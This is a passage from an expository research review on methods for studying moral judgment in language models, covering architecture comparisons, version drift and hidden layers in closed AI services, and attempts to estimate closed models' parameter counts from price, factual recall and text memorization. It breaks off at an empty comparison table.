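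The fitted law predicted the loss of both 7-billion-parameter models to within 0.3%, even though it was based on models of up to 1 billion parameters. For Olmo 3 32B, it predicted a loss of 2.05 and the actual loss was 2.02. That error is as large as the difference between the two architectures at 7 billion parameters (2.14 against 2.17), so the law is not yet precise enough to compare architectures at 32 billion.

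Separate findings that hybrids do better than Transformers and that larger models do better can't be combined to predict how a large hybrid will behave. Researchers therefore need to report an architecture effect with the scale at which they measured it. To apply the finding to another system, a researcher needs to know that system's design and approximate size.

### Architecture effects on different tasks

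The two designs also have different strengths in theory. Attention can look up any earlier token, which helps with recall, such as finding one entry in a long list. A recurrent layer keeps a summary of fixed size, so it cannot store an arbitrarily long list. However, some recurrent designs can track a long series of updates, such as repeated swaps between variables in a program. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a Transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for arbitrarily long series.

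Merrill and colleagues confirmed this pattern with small models trained on artificial tasks. Their hybrid was nearly perfect on a task that required both tracking and recall, while the Transformer and the purely recurrent model got worse as the task became harder. The result depended on a detail of the recurrent layer that lets it represent a swap. Without that detail, the hybrid's accuracy on the hardest version fell to 57%. In the 1-billion-parameter language models, however, removing it made almost no difference (0.667 bits per byte without it and 0.669 with it). The effect of a design choice can vary greatly between tasks, so neither result predicts how this one would affect moral judgment.

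Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, looked for the same strengths in ordinary text. They ran Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B on identical passages and compared the probabilities the models gave to each correct next token. On average, the hybrid's probability was about 3.9% higher on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and about 2.4% higher on function words, such as "the" and "of". The advantage nearly vanished on phrases that repeated earlier text, which attention can copy.

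Another test used short artificial passages with 32 to 1,024 tokens between a clue and the word that depended on it. The hybrid did better at tracking which person had which role or attribute, and the Transformer did better at closing brackets.

These differences could change results on a moral test even if the models' moral preferences were the same. On the Moral Machine scenarios, a hybrid that more accurately recalled which characters were in each case might score closer to the human average only because it made fewer mistakes about who would die.

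### Dense models and mixtures of experts

The closed and open systems in the moral studies differ more often in whether they are dense or mixtures of experts, and it is harder to match models for this comparison. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts, has 3.3 billion active parameters and 30.5 billion in total. A dense model with 3.3 billion parameters would take about the same compute to train on the same tokens, but would have only a ninth as many weights. A dense model with 30.5 billion parameters would have the same number of weights, but take nine times the compute. An experimenter has to choose whether to match compute or total parameters, and the result may depend on the choice. If compute is matched, any advantage of the mixture of experts could come from the routing or just from the extra weights.

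Comparing finished models doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of training data. Merrill and colleagues list benchmark results for Kimi Linear, a hybrid mixture of experts with 48 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. By the 6ND formula, it took about 1.0 × 10²³ operations to train, compared with 2.6 × 10²³ for Olmo Hybrid, which is dense. Yet it scored 68.5 in mathematics against Olmo Hybrid's 55.1. The two models learned from different data, so the higher score may not be due to the mixture of experts, and Merrill and colleagues warn against using such comparisons to judge architectures.

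The question format even affects which model scores higher. Kimi Linear led by 77.1 to 64.0 when the models had to write answers to *Jeopardy!* trivia questions, but Olmo Hybrid led by 89.3 to 54.1 when they had to choose from a list of options. Moral tests in which the model answers "Case 1" or "Case 2" resemble the second format, so a gap between architectures on such a test may partly reflect how well each model handles labelled options.

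### Moral concepts inside a mixture of experts

One study of morality, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), does include a mixture of experts alongside dense models. It examines both the answers and the internal workings of seven pairs of models, each with a base and an instruction-tuned version. Six pairs are dense models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The seventh pair is the mixture of experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

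The study uses Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, the researchers gave the models about 200 short scenarios and recorded the activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer. They subtracted the average activation for other scenarios, such as breaches of etiquette, to get a direction for that foundation. They tested whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with the foundation lay further along this direction than posts about ordinary social norms.

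All seven base models separated all five foundations. The separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71, in units of roughly one standard deviation. The mixture-of-experts model therefore represented the foundations as distinct directions before any post-training, as the dense models did. The separation was strongest in one of the smallest models, Qwen2.5-7B.

The effect of instruction tuning on these representations varied more with model family than with architecture. Tuning increased the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B and for sanctity in Mistral-7B, but reduced it for all five moral foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. The changes in Qwen3-30B-A3B and the larger Qwen2.5 models were smaller, and most were also reductions.

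The researchers then added each direction to a model's activations while it answered a moral questionnaire and measured how strongly its answers responded. After instruction tuning, all four Qwen models, including the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, responded only about a quarter to half as strongly as before. In the dense models from other developers, the response increased, from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B. If routing tokens to experts were the main influence, Qwen3-30B-A3B should have differed from the dense Qwen models. Its similarity to them suggests that Qwen's training matters more here, although one mixture-of-experts model isn't enough to rule out a smaller effect of architecture.

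Another result is easier to mistake for an architecture effect. Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features, to find the layers where features best matched the moral directions. The match peaked around layers 15 to 19 in the two Llama models and in the final layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. But the autoencoder for that Qwen model has about 33,000 features, versus about 131,000 for the others, so the measuring tool differed as well as the model. Qwen2.5-7B, which is dense, also had a strong match in its late layers.

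Yu and colleagues say they chose Qwen3-30B-A3B both as their mixture-of-experts model and to test Qwen's newer pretraining data, so architecture and data change together. The only factor they say they cannot isolate is the reinforcement learning Qwen used to improve reasoning. The same caution should apply to the architecture, since no dense model in the study shares the newer data.

### Reasoning is not an architecture

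Extended reasoning does not require a new architecture, although researchers sometimes describe it as an architectural innovation. A model that thinks before it answers can have exactly the same network as one that doesn't, and in Madur's experiment even the weights stayed the same. The difference comes from training, which teaches the model to write useful intermediate steps, and from extra computation during use, since every additional token takes another pass through the same layers.

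The Olmo pair shows this well because its developers put both architectures through nearly the same post-training stages. They trained the models first on long reasoning traces and then on direct answers. The table gives the models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, after each stage.

| Model | After training to think first | After training to answer directly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B | 57.6 | 7.2 |
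| Olmo Hybrid 7B | 55.2 | 8.8 |

Switching from thinking to direct answers lowered both models' scores by more than 45 points, while changing the architecture shifted scores by at most 2.4 points. The reasoning coefficient in Takemoto's regression is therefore evidence about training and inference, but not much evidence about the structure of the network.

Architecture may still affect how much reasoning helps. A Transformer that can't track a long series of updates internally can write down the result of each update and read it back. The performance gap between two architectures might therefore be much smaller when the models reason before answering than when they answer directly.

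### What a matched moral experiment would need

None of the moral judgment studies described so far compares two architectures trained on the same data. Merrill and colleagues leave the question of how switching to a hybrid affects safety behaviour to future work. But they have released Olmo Hybrid, so other researchers could give it and Olmo 3 the emotional wording test or the Moral Machine scenarios.

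Researchers would need to test the models at several stages. On general knowledge, the hybrid led by 5.6 points after training on reasoning traces, 4.8 after instruction tuning and 4.5 after preference training. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it was 0.5 points ahead after the first stage, 3.7 behind after the second and 12.0 behind after the third. Both models received identical instruction and preference data, so the same post-training can affect two architectures very differently. A moral difference found only in the final versions might come from how each design responds to preference training.

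As in comparisons of size, the researchers would also need to train each design several times, perhaps with smaller models, to rule out chance. Besides balancing the answer labels, they should ask factual questions about each scenario, such as how many people are in each group, to check whether one model merely follows the text better.

The software that runs the models also needs checking. Olmo Hybrid's scores dropped sharply unless Merrill and colleagues switched off two standard speed optimizations. They suspect that small rounding errors build up as the recurrent layers update their summary, a problem that attention layers don't have in the same way. Someone who ran both models with default settings could mistake a software fault for an effect of architecture on moral judgment.

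## What a closed service hides

Olmo Hybrid's developers could link a sudden drop in its scores to two speed optimizations because they had the weights and controlled the software. Someone testing a closed service would have seen only the worse answers. Michaelov and colleagues argue that such missing information makes closed models unsuitable for most research that aims to generalize about language models.

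### The argument

Researchers who report how GPT-5.1 rated several thousand situations usually want to predict how it will rate others, and perhaps explain why. According to Michaelov and colleagues, this requires three things that closed services don't provide.

- **A stable system.** Past answers are a guide to future ones only if the same name keeps referring to the same system. Closed providers change and withdraw their models, which creates the versioning problem.
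- **A separable model.** Researchers can credit a behaviour to a language model only if they can tell its contribution from that of everything around it. A closed service returns the combined result, which creates the credit assignment problem.
- **The relevant measurements.** Many hypotheses concern the probabilities a model assigns or the activations inside it. A closed service returns text, which creates the information restriction problem.

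How much this matters depends on the aim of the research. A closed model can serve as an existence proof, because a single success shows that some system can do the task, whatever happens to that system later. It can also produce solutions that people then check, such as a mathematical proof. Evaluating what a closed model does is possible only in principle, because researchers would have to overcome the versioning problem. Comparing it with another model would also require overcoming the credit assignment problem, and explaining its behaviour from its outputs would require overcoming all three problems. Researchers cannot explain its behaviour by its internal mechanism at all. Open weights are enough for all these aims except the last, which may also require the training data or code.

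Saim and Jiang's claim about scale counts as an explanation, so all three problems apply to the two closed systems in their study.

### Changes behind a model's name

The best-known evidence on versioning is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One test asked the models whether a number was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version skipped the reasoning and just answered. The June version of GPT-4 was also less willing to answer sensitive questions and opinion surveys, which are closer to moral judgment.

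Those accuracy figures come from a revised test. In the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". They concluded that all the versions were equally bad at the task and only the default answer had changed. Developers regularly fine-tune their models, which can change how a model responds to a prompt without removing any of its abilities.

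The revised test, with 500 primes and 500 composites, partly supports both sides. The June version did call about 99% of the numbers composite. But the March version scored 84%, and it would have scored only about 50% if it had nearly always guessed "prime". The choice of composites probably explains the discrepancy. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and left out any with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 95% of those have a factor below 30, and two thirds end in an even digit or a 5. The March version could apparently recognise many of these easy composites while calling the hard ones prime.

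A moral test with unbalanced scenarios can mislead in the same way if an update changes which answer label a model favours. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes Zou as saying that it is hard to call either model better or worse in general.

Chen and colleagues compared snapshots that OpenAI offered as separate versions, so their results show how much an update can change, but not that one name can give different results over time. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, from tests of harmful and helpful behaviour in conversations. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, under the same name, the ratio was roughly reversed. The August figures came from an earlier benchmark run, so differences in testing may have contributed, but GPT-4o's results hardly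 changed between the two sets of tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that the provider can point the GPT-5 name at an updated version.

Even a dated model name may not guarantee that the model stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide how much to invest in a start-up, and varied only the founder's name, pronouns and university. Facchini sent GPT-4.1 the same 5,400 prompts on 14 September 2025 and again exactly a year later, using a name that specifies one dated snapshot. By the second run, the advantage GPT-4.1 gave to founders from Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. The software didn't record which model answered in 2025, so Facchini treats a change on OpenAI's side as an interpretation and not an established cause. Founders from elite universities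 received more in all 16 runs, which covered models from five developers, so the direction of the bias was more stable than its size.

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that providers could reduce the versioning problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available and assuring users that they are doing both. They know of no provider that does all three. If Facchini's interpretation is right, choosing an exact version is of limited use without the assurances.

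Providers also retire old versions. By September 2026 they had retired two of the four models Facchini tested in 2025, and a third was no longer available through the original service. Providers' notice periods ranged from zero to six months, and in both cases that Facchini could check, the provider gave less notice than it had promised. Researchers can't repeat a moral study of a retired closed model, however carefully the study was described.

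Some disagreement between two tests is ordinary noise, because services usually pick their answers partly at random. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked hosted models identical questions about moral dilemmas days or weeks apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Luna 85.6%. Yet GPT-5.6-Luna's average leaning between following a moral rule and serving the greater good moved by less than 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. Someone who compared only individual answers might have concluded that OpenAI had updated the model, but the averages provided no evidence of an update. In a separate case study, Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's behaviour did change over seven weeks under the same name.

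### What surrounds the model

A service's answers might differ from what its language model would produce alone, even if the service never changed. Providers can add a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's text), filter the output, search the web, draw on earlier conversations or have the model reason out of the user's sight. They also choose a decoding strategy, the rule for picking each token from the model's probabilities. According to Michaelov and colleagues, outsiders currently have no reliable way to separate these influences. Providers could solve the problem by offering the language model without the rest of the service, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3.

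The service may also answer with a different model from the one requested. From 8 October 2026, Google routed requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google documented the change, so Facchini could request 3.8 by name and keep the two sets of results apart. Researchers who collected data before and after that date without checking would have combined results from two models under one label.

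The program that sends the question can add text too. Huang intercepted what providers' command-line programs sent along with a 1,295-character moral question. Even at its minimum setting, Anthropic's program added 505 characters. OpenAI's added descriptions of four tools, totalling about 1,072 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Huang's estimate was too imprecise to show whether the additions changed the answers.

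Reasoning settings are a poor guide to how much a model reasons. When Huang requested a low level of reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls, and GPT-5.6-Luna generated none in 60.5%. A researcher who recorded only the setting could report that reasoning had no effect on moral verdicts when hardly any had occurred. Providers report the number of reasoning tokens, so researchers can check how much a model reasoned even when they can't read the reasoning.

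### Open models on someone else's computers

Researchers often test open-weight models through a hosting company instead of running the weights themselves. Madur, for example, reached DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B through Together AI. Michaelov and colleagues seem too optimistic when they write that such services resolve the versioning problem.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao et al., 2024) tested 31 endpoints, the addresses through which companies serve a model, for Llama models. It compared samples of answers from each endpoint with samples from a reference copy of the weights Meta had released, to test whether both could plausibly have come from the same distribution. At 11 endpoints, the answers followed a different distribution. One possible reason is quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory.

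A significant result doesn't show how much the difference would affect moral ratings, and a non-significant one applies only to the prompts sampled. But anyone with enough computing power can download the Llama weights and make the comparison. For a closed model, the provider's own service is the only reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared official services with "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. On mathematics and science questions, the answers that one shadow API attributed to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed significantly from the official ones. This method can expose a false copy, but it can't show whether the official service still runs last year's model unless someone saved a sample of answers at the time.

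### Probabilities and internal states

Two early closed models, GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, let users look up the probability of any token they chose, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since then that does. Asking a model to state its confidence does not replace this, because the number it writes may not match the probability it assigns.

Text alone may be enough to determine a model's moral verdicts. Huang let models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the replies. The classifiers agreed 99.3% of the time, and the resulting verdicts correlated well with the models' graded ratings. The lack of internal evidence is a bigger problem for explaining those verdicts.

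Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, studied one closed model, GPT-5, and two open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Each model reasoned about moral cases in four steps, and a separate model judged which ethical theory, such as one based on duties or one based on consequences, dominated each step. The dominant theory changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time in all three models, so they looked similar by this measure.

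The researchers then applied simple classifiers to the activations of the two open-weight models. Information about the ethical theories was easiest to read at layer 63 of 81 in Llama and at layer 17 of 81 in Qwen. Altering the activations strengthened the link between consistent use of one theory and accuracy in Qwen, but removed it in Llama. So models with similar outputs can differ considerably inside, and no one can tell from GPT-5's outputs alone which of the two it resembles, if either.

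### What developers disclose

Developers publish least about the factors that researchers need to control for when making claims about model size. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual assessment of developers, found companies most opaque about training data, training compute, and the use and impact of their main models after release. Companies tend to publish test results for capabilities and risks, but give little detail on their methods or on how far the test material overlaps with the training data. Developers of open models scored above average.

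The details a closed service withholds directly affect moral studies. Outsiders need the parameter count and the number of training tokens to calculate a model's training compute with the 6ND formula. If the provider doesn't report overlap between training and test data, they also cannot tell whether the model was trained on Social-Chem-101 or ETHICS, both of which have been public since 2020.

Size and architecture are no easier to find. The full name of one model in Madur's study, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, gives its total and active parameter counts, which shows that it is a mixture of experts. The names Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash indicate neither parameter counts nor architecture.

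Providers disclose some details of their services. Anthropic publishes part of the system prompt for Claude, and Michaelov and colleagues say few other providers do this. All the services that Facchini tested in 2026 returned the name of the model that answered, and it always matched the model requested. But the name doesn't identify the filters, default settings or hardware in use, and a change in any of these could alter the answers.

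### One steady model, several explanations

In the emotion study, GPT-5.1's average ratings barely changed. Saim and Jiang leave open whether this reflects robustness or insensitivity to emotional cues that should matter. Either way, its outputs are consistent with several possible causes.

- **Size.** A larger model may learn to separate what a person did from how that person felt.
- **Training on moral content.** OpenAI may have trained the model to judge actions consistently, which could work at many sizes.
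- **Familiar material.** The model may have learned accepted verdicts on these situations, or on similar ones, and may repeat them whatever emotion is added.
- **Hidden instructions.** A system prompt could tell the model to stay neutral. This is more likely in a chat product, where hidden system prompts are the norm, than in a service for programmers.
- **Hidden reasoning.** The model may work through each case before giving a number. In Huang's experiments, reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias in yes-or-no questions from −0.91 to about −0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, with no change in the model's size.

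Suppose that GPT-5.1's language model would shift its ratings by 0.9 points on its own, and that a hidden instruction removes 0.8 of this. The service then shifts by 0.1. It would also shift by 0.1 if there were no instruction and the model shifted by only 0.1 on its own. Testing more situations would give a more precise estimate of the service's shift, but would not show which explanation is right.

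Familiar material may also have affected the results of another moral test. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never chose insider trading in 27,000 trials, however the researchers reworded the scenario. The paper suggests that the models may have robust moral dispositions, or that their developers may have trained them to recognise and refuse this published scenario. Because GPT-OSS 120B is open-weight, researchers could look inside it for signs that it recognises the scenario, but they can't do this with the two closed models.

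Better tests could still narrow the list for GPT-5.1. Newly written situations would help to reveal whether it depends on familiar ones. Huang's study also shows how to distinguish real steadiness from a lack of opportunity to waver. Three models there had almost no yes-or-no bias on average:

- GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, where the form of the question could easily have tipped its answer, and it still showed little bias. This is good evidence of robustness.
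- Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, so its bias had little chance to appear. Its answers also contained two large biases that pulled in opposite directions.
- Claude Opus 5, with maximum reasoning, answered so decisively that the data could not settle the question.

An emotion study could similarly check whether GPT-5.1's ratings change more for situations that are difficult for it. Such a test would not separate the effect of size from the effect of training, because both act through the same weights. Even if OpenAI offered the language model without the rest of the service, researchers would still need a second model that differed only in size.

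### Objections and replies

The most common argument for studying closed systems is that people use them. Michaelov and colleagues accept this argument for research on how deployed products affect individuals and society, and on possible harms, where a single documented case can matter. Saim and Jiang's results for GPT-5.1 are therefore useful to anyone who relied on the version they tested. The results describe how one product responded to emotional wording at one time, and this description doesn't depend on knowing the product's size.

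A second argument for studying closed systems is that only they may have the ability in question. Michaelov and colleagues reply that readers shouldn't take claims of superior performance at face value when nobody can make a reliable comparison, and that researchers shouldn't choose a closed model on reported performance alone. This reply is less convincing when the gap is large. On a test of choosing the more moral of two actions, Huang and colleagues measured 98.8% accuracy for GPT-5, 74.8% for Llama-3.3-70B and 49.9% for Qwen2.5-72B. With 400 scenarios, chance can't explain a 24-point lead, so anyone studying near-perfect performance on this task had a good reason to use GPT-5. Michaelov and colleagues' framework allows this as an existence proof. The cause of the gap remains unknown, and Qwen's score, which matches random guessing, may reflect trouble with the answer format as much as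 poor moral judgment.

A more practical objection is that large open-weight models need expensive hardware and some expertise. Michaelov and colleagues point to shared facilities in the United States and Europe that give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open models. They add that a cheaper experiment has little value if its conclusions are unreliable.

Open-weight models have confounders too, such as undisclosed training data. Michaelov and colleagues agree, and recommend fully open models such as Pythia and OLMo where possible. Anyone can rerun the emotion test on the two Llama models, but their difference in version would still obscure the effect of size. Michaelov and colleagues also want reviewers to be able to reject papers that draw conclusions from closed models without justifying their use. Reviewers could then reject an unsupported claim about GPT-5.1's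 size, but the rule would not apply to a claim about the two Llama models because their weights are open.

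## Estimating the size of a closed model

To put a closed model on a size trend, a researcher has to estimate its size. Takemoto took his estimates for GPT and Claude from "published literature", for which he cites only *MEDEC* by Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2025), a paper about errors in medical notes.

### Where the numbers came from

Ben Abacha and colleagues collected 3,848 clinical texts to test whether language models can find and correct medical mistakes. They list approximate parameter counts for most of the models they tested: about 200 billion for GPT-4o, 1.76 trillion for GPT-4, 175 billion for both ChatGPT and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 8 billion for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers explain that they took these figures only from public articles, "cannot vouch for their accuracy", and included them to put the results in context. A footnote lists five web addresses, including AI blogs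 and a shortened link that hides its destination. Readers could easily mistake the figures for inside knowledge, because three of the seven authors work at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

Takemoto calls the sizes estimates but doesn't repeat the warning. He can't have taken all of them from the list, because it only covers models released up to the end of 2024, and any later GPT or Claude model would need a figure from another source. His size range also ends at 1 trillion, so he can't have used 1.76 trillion for GPT-4.

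The figures may still be roughly right, but they can support a trend only if outsiders can estimate the size of a closed model accurately enough.

### Serving speed and price

One way to estimate a closed model's size is from how fast it generates text and how much it costs to use. A larger model needs more computation and memory for each token, so on the same hardware it is slower, more expensive to run, or both. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, applied this method to GPT-4o for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

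1. GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens per second for each user and cost $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo produced at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60.
2. Epoch AI had a model of the cost of running GPT-4 on Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 per chip per hour. It gave the cost per token at each speed, both for GPT-4 and for hypothetical smaller versions of it.
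3. Allowing for OpenAI's likely mark-up, Erdil judged that a version about an eighth the size of GPT-4 would match GPT-4o's speed and price.
4. He took GPT-4 to have 1.8 trillion parameters, and an eighth of that is a little over 200 billion.

Erdil warns that the result could easily be off by a factor of 2. It also depends on the 1.8 trillion figure, which OpenAI has not published, and on the assumption that GPT-4o is a scaled-down GPT-4. If GPT-4o is a mixture of experts that uses a smaller share of its weights for each token than GPT-4 does, it could be just as fast with more total parameters.

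The result matches the medical paper's 200 billion, although the articles behind that paper may have used similar reasoning about speed and price. The two estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ. Erdil guessed around 400 billion parameters, based on a speed of about 60 tokens per second and a price of $15 per million output tokens, while the medical paper gives 175 billion.

### Price alone

Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, estimated the sizes of closed models from their prices, without modelling the hardware. They took a public dataset of about 276 models and used those of known size to fit a power law between parameter count and the price of input tokens. They fitted a separate curve for each year from 2024 to 2026, with R² values of 0.53, 0.45 and 0.58, and applied the curves to the prices of closed models.

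Price rises more slowly than size, so a small difference in price implies a large difference in estimated size. The published estimates imply that size grows with the square of price on the 2026 curve and with roughly the cube on the 2025 curve. Doubling a model's price therefore quadruples its estimated size on the 2026 curve and multiplies it by about eight on the 2025 curve.

Estimating size from price with a different curve for each year produces some odd results. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, cost $1.75 per million input tokens and is estimated at 74 trillion parameters. GPT-5.4, released three months later, cost $2.50 and is estimated at 11 trillion. The estimate for the more expensive model is less than a sixth as large only because it uses the 2026 curve, which would put GPT-5.2 at about 5.6 trillion.

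The method puts GPT-5.2 Pro, priced at $21, at about 144,560 trillion parameters. Premoli and colleagues call this estimate "likely inaccurate" and suggest that the model's price may include a premium unrelated to size. They consider the method reliable only within the range of the calibration data. But the estimates for all eight closed models in their table exceed 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the largest open-weight models.

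### Factual recall

A model's answers also contain information about its size. A model can work out a sum it has never seen, but to give the year a small town in Maine was founded, it has to have stored that fact. Earlier research found that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) used this relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models from how many obscure facts they can recall.

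The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. An easy one asks for the capital of Norway, and one of the hardest asks which body of water the Bolshaya Khopa in northern Russia flows into. A model's score, A, is its average accuracy over the seven tiers. In the current version of the paper, Li fits a straight line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

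A = 0.159 log₁₀ N + 0.242

N is the total parameter count in billions, and the constant 0.242 is the value implied by the published estimates. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, one solves the equation for N:

N = 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an exponent of 3.67 and an estimated size of about 4.7 trillion parameters. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, from 1.5 to 15 trillion.

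The line's R² of 0.91 makes size estimates for individual models seem more precise than they are, because R² measures how well size predicts the score across models that differ in size by a factor of more than 10,000. A change of one percentage point in a model's accuracy changes its estimated size by about 16%.

Li also checked the method by leaving out each open-weight model in turn and estimating its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 2, but some were much worse. The estimate for Llama-3.3-70B, one of the models in the emotion study, was about four times too large. The method estimated Nemotron-70B, which NVIDIA had post-trained heavily, at 490 billion parameters. It estimated Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at 18 billion, possibly because Scout refuses many questions.

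Refusals are a particular problem for closed models, because a refusal earns no more credit than a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On one of the hard tiers, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one refused 85%. The formula converts the gap in scores into a 22-fold difference in size, but most of the gap probably comes from a change in when the model declines to answer. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

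### Two corrections and a revision

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Its scoring method subtracted a point for every wrong answer to discourage guessing. Two outside researchers, Sturgeon and Chan, reran the analysis and found two problems.

According to the paper, a model's score on a tier could fall below zero, but the code raised negative scores to zero. Small models guess a lot on hard questions, so this raised their scores and flattened the fitted line. On a flatter line, a given lead over smaller models corresponds to a larger difference in size, so the size estimates for the best closed models went up. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, for example because several researchers shared the name in the question.

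Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. The two researchers took the drop as evidence that the estimates depend too heavily on choices in the method, and they didn't offer 1.5 trillion as the true size.

In reply, the paper's author listed results for twelve combinations of settings, in which the estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He agreed that he should have reported a range, and said the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

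Li credits the check in the revised paper, having removed 89 flawed questions and dropped the penalty for wrong answers, and now reports bands. Without the penalty, the rule about negative scores is irrelevant. The new band for GPT-5.5 includes the original estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters, and the corrected estimate of 1.5 trillion is at its lower edge.

The size estimates depend on the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, GPT-4.1 is estimated at 2.2 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.7 at 538 billion. With a penalty of two points per wrong answer, Opus 4.7 becomes the larger, at 1.5 trillion against 1.3 trillion, because it refuses when GPT-4.1 would guess. The R² for the open-weight models stays between 0.91 and 0.94 whatever the penalty, so a good fit to them doesn't show which penalty is right for closed models. Li also has only two calibration points above one trillion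 parameters, so the highest estimates rely on extending the fitted line well past the data.

### Recall of famous texts

A lower bound on size is easier to defend than an estimate. Nikolić (2026) obtained lower bounds in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* by giving models short fragments of famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the Bible, and asking for the next word.

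The method assumes that these texts are about equally common in every large model's training data, and that a model's size affects how well it remembers them more than anything else does. Nikolić used 37 famous texts, with fragments of 4 to 24 tokens, and four obscure recent texts to measure how well each model predicts words it hasn't memorised. This gives 444 accuracy figures per model. Principal component analysis reduces them to a single index, z, which a curve then converts into a size in billions:

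N = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

The curve had an R² of 0.95 across 19 dense open-weight models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of 2 of the true size. He therefore halves the estimate to get a lower bound.

Nikolić also gets a lower bound by comparing the closed model directly with dense models of known size. If the closed model is significantly better at recalling the texts than one of them, he takes it to be at least as large as that model, and he reports whichever of the two bounds is higher. When he compared the dense models with one another, about 9% of the results indicating that one was larger were wrong. The comparisons also can't establish a bound above 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest dense model in the set.

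Nikolić tested the bounds on 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models, and no bound exceeded the model's true parameter count. But the bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of that count, so there is no reliable way to turn a bound into an estimate. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, for example, has a trillion parameters and a bound of only 111 billion.

One result also casts doubt on the reasoning behind the bounds. Nikolić argues that a mixture of experts can't recall more than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, so the curve shouldn't overestimate its total. But WizardLM-2 has 176 billion parameters, and the curve gave an estimate of 302 billion. The bound was valid only because he had halved the estimate.

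For GPT-4o, the method gives a lower bound of 111 billion parameters, which is consistent with 200 billion. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model behind ChatGPT, the lower bound is only 9 billion. The estimate before halving is 17 billion, about a tenth of the 175 billion that the medical paper gives for ChatGPT. A lower bound can't rule out 175 billion, but this one gives little support for it.

### How well the methods agree

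Li's formula provides another check on GPT-4o's size. GPT-4o's score of 65.4% corresponds to about 390 billion parameters, with an interval from 120 billion to 1.2 trillion. Both the rumoured 200 billion and twice that number are therefore plausible.

For newer models, the disagreement is larger. The table gives estimates in trillions of parameters, with each method's uncertainty range in brackets.

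| Model | From price (Premoli and colleagues) | From factual recall (Li) | Lower bound from famous texts (Nikolić) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
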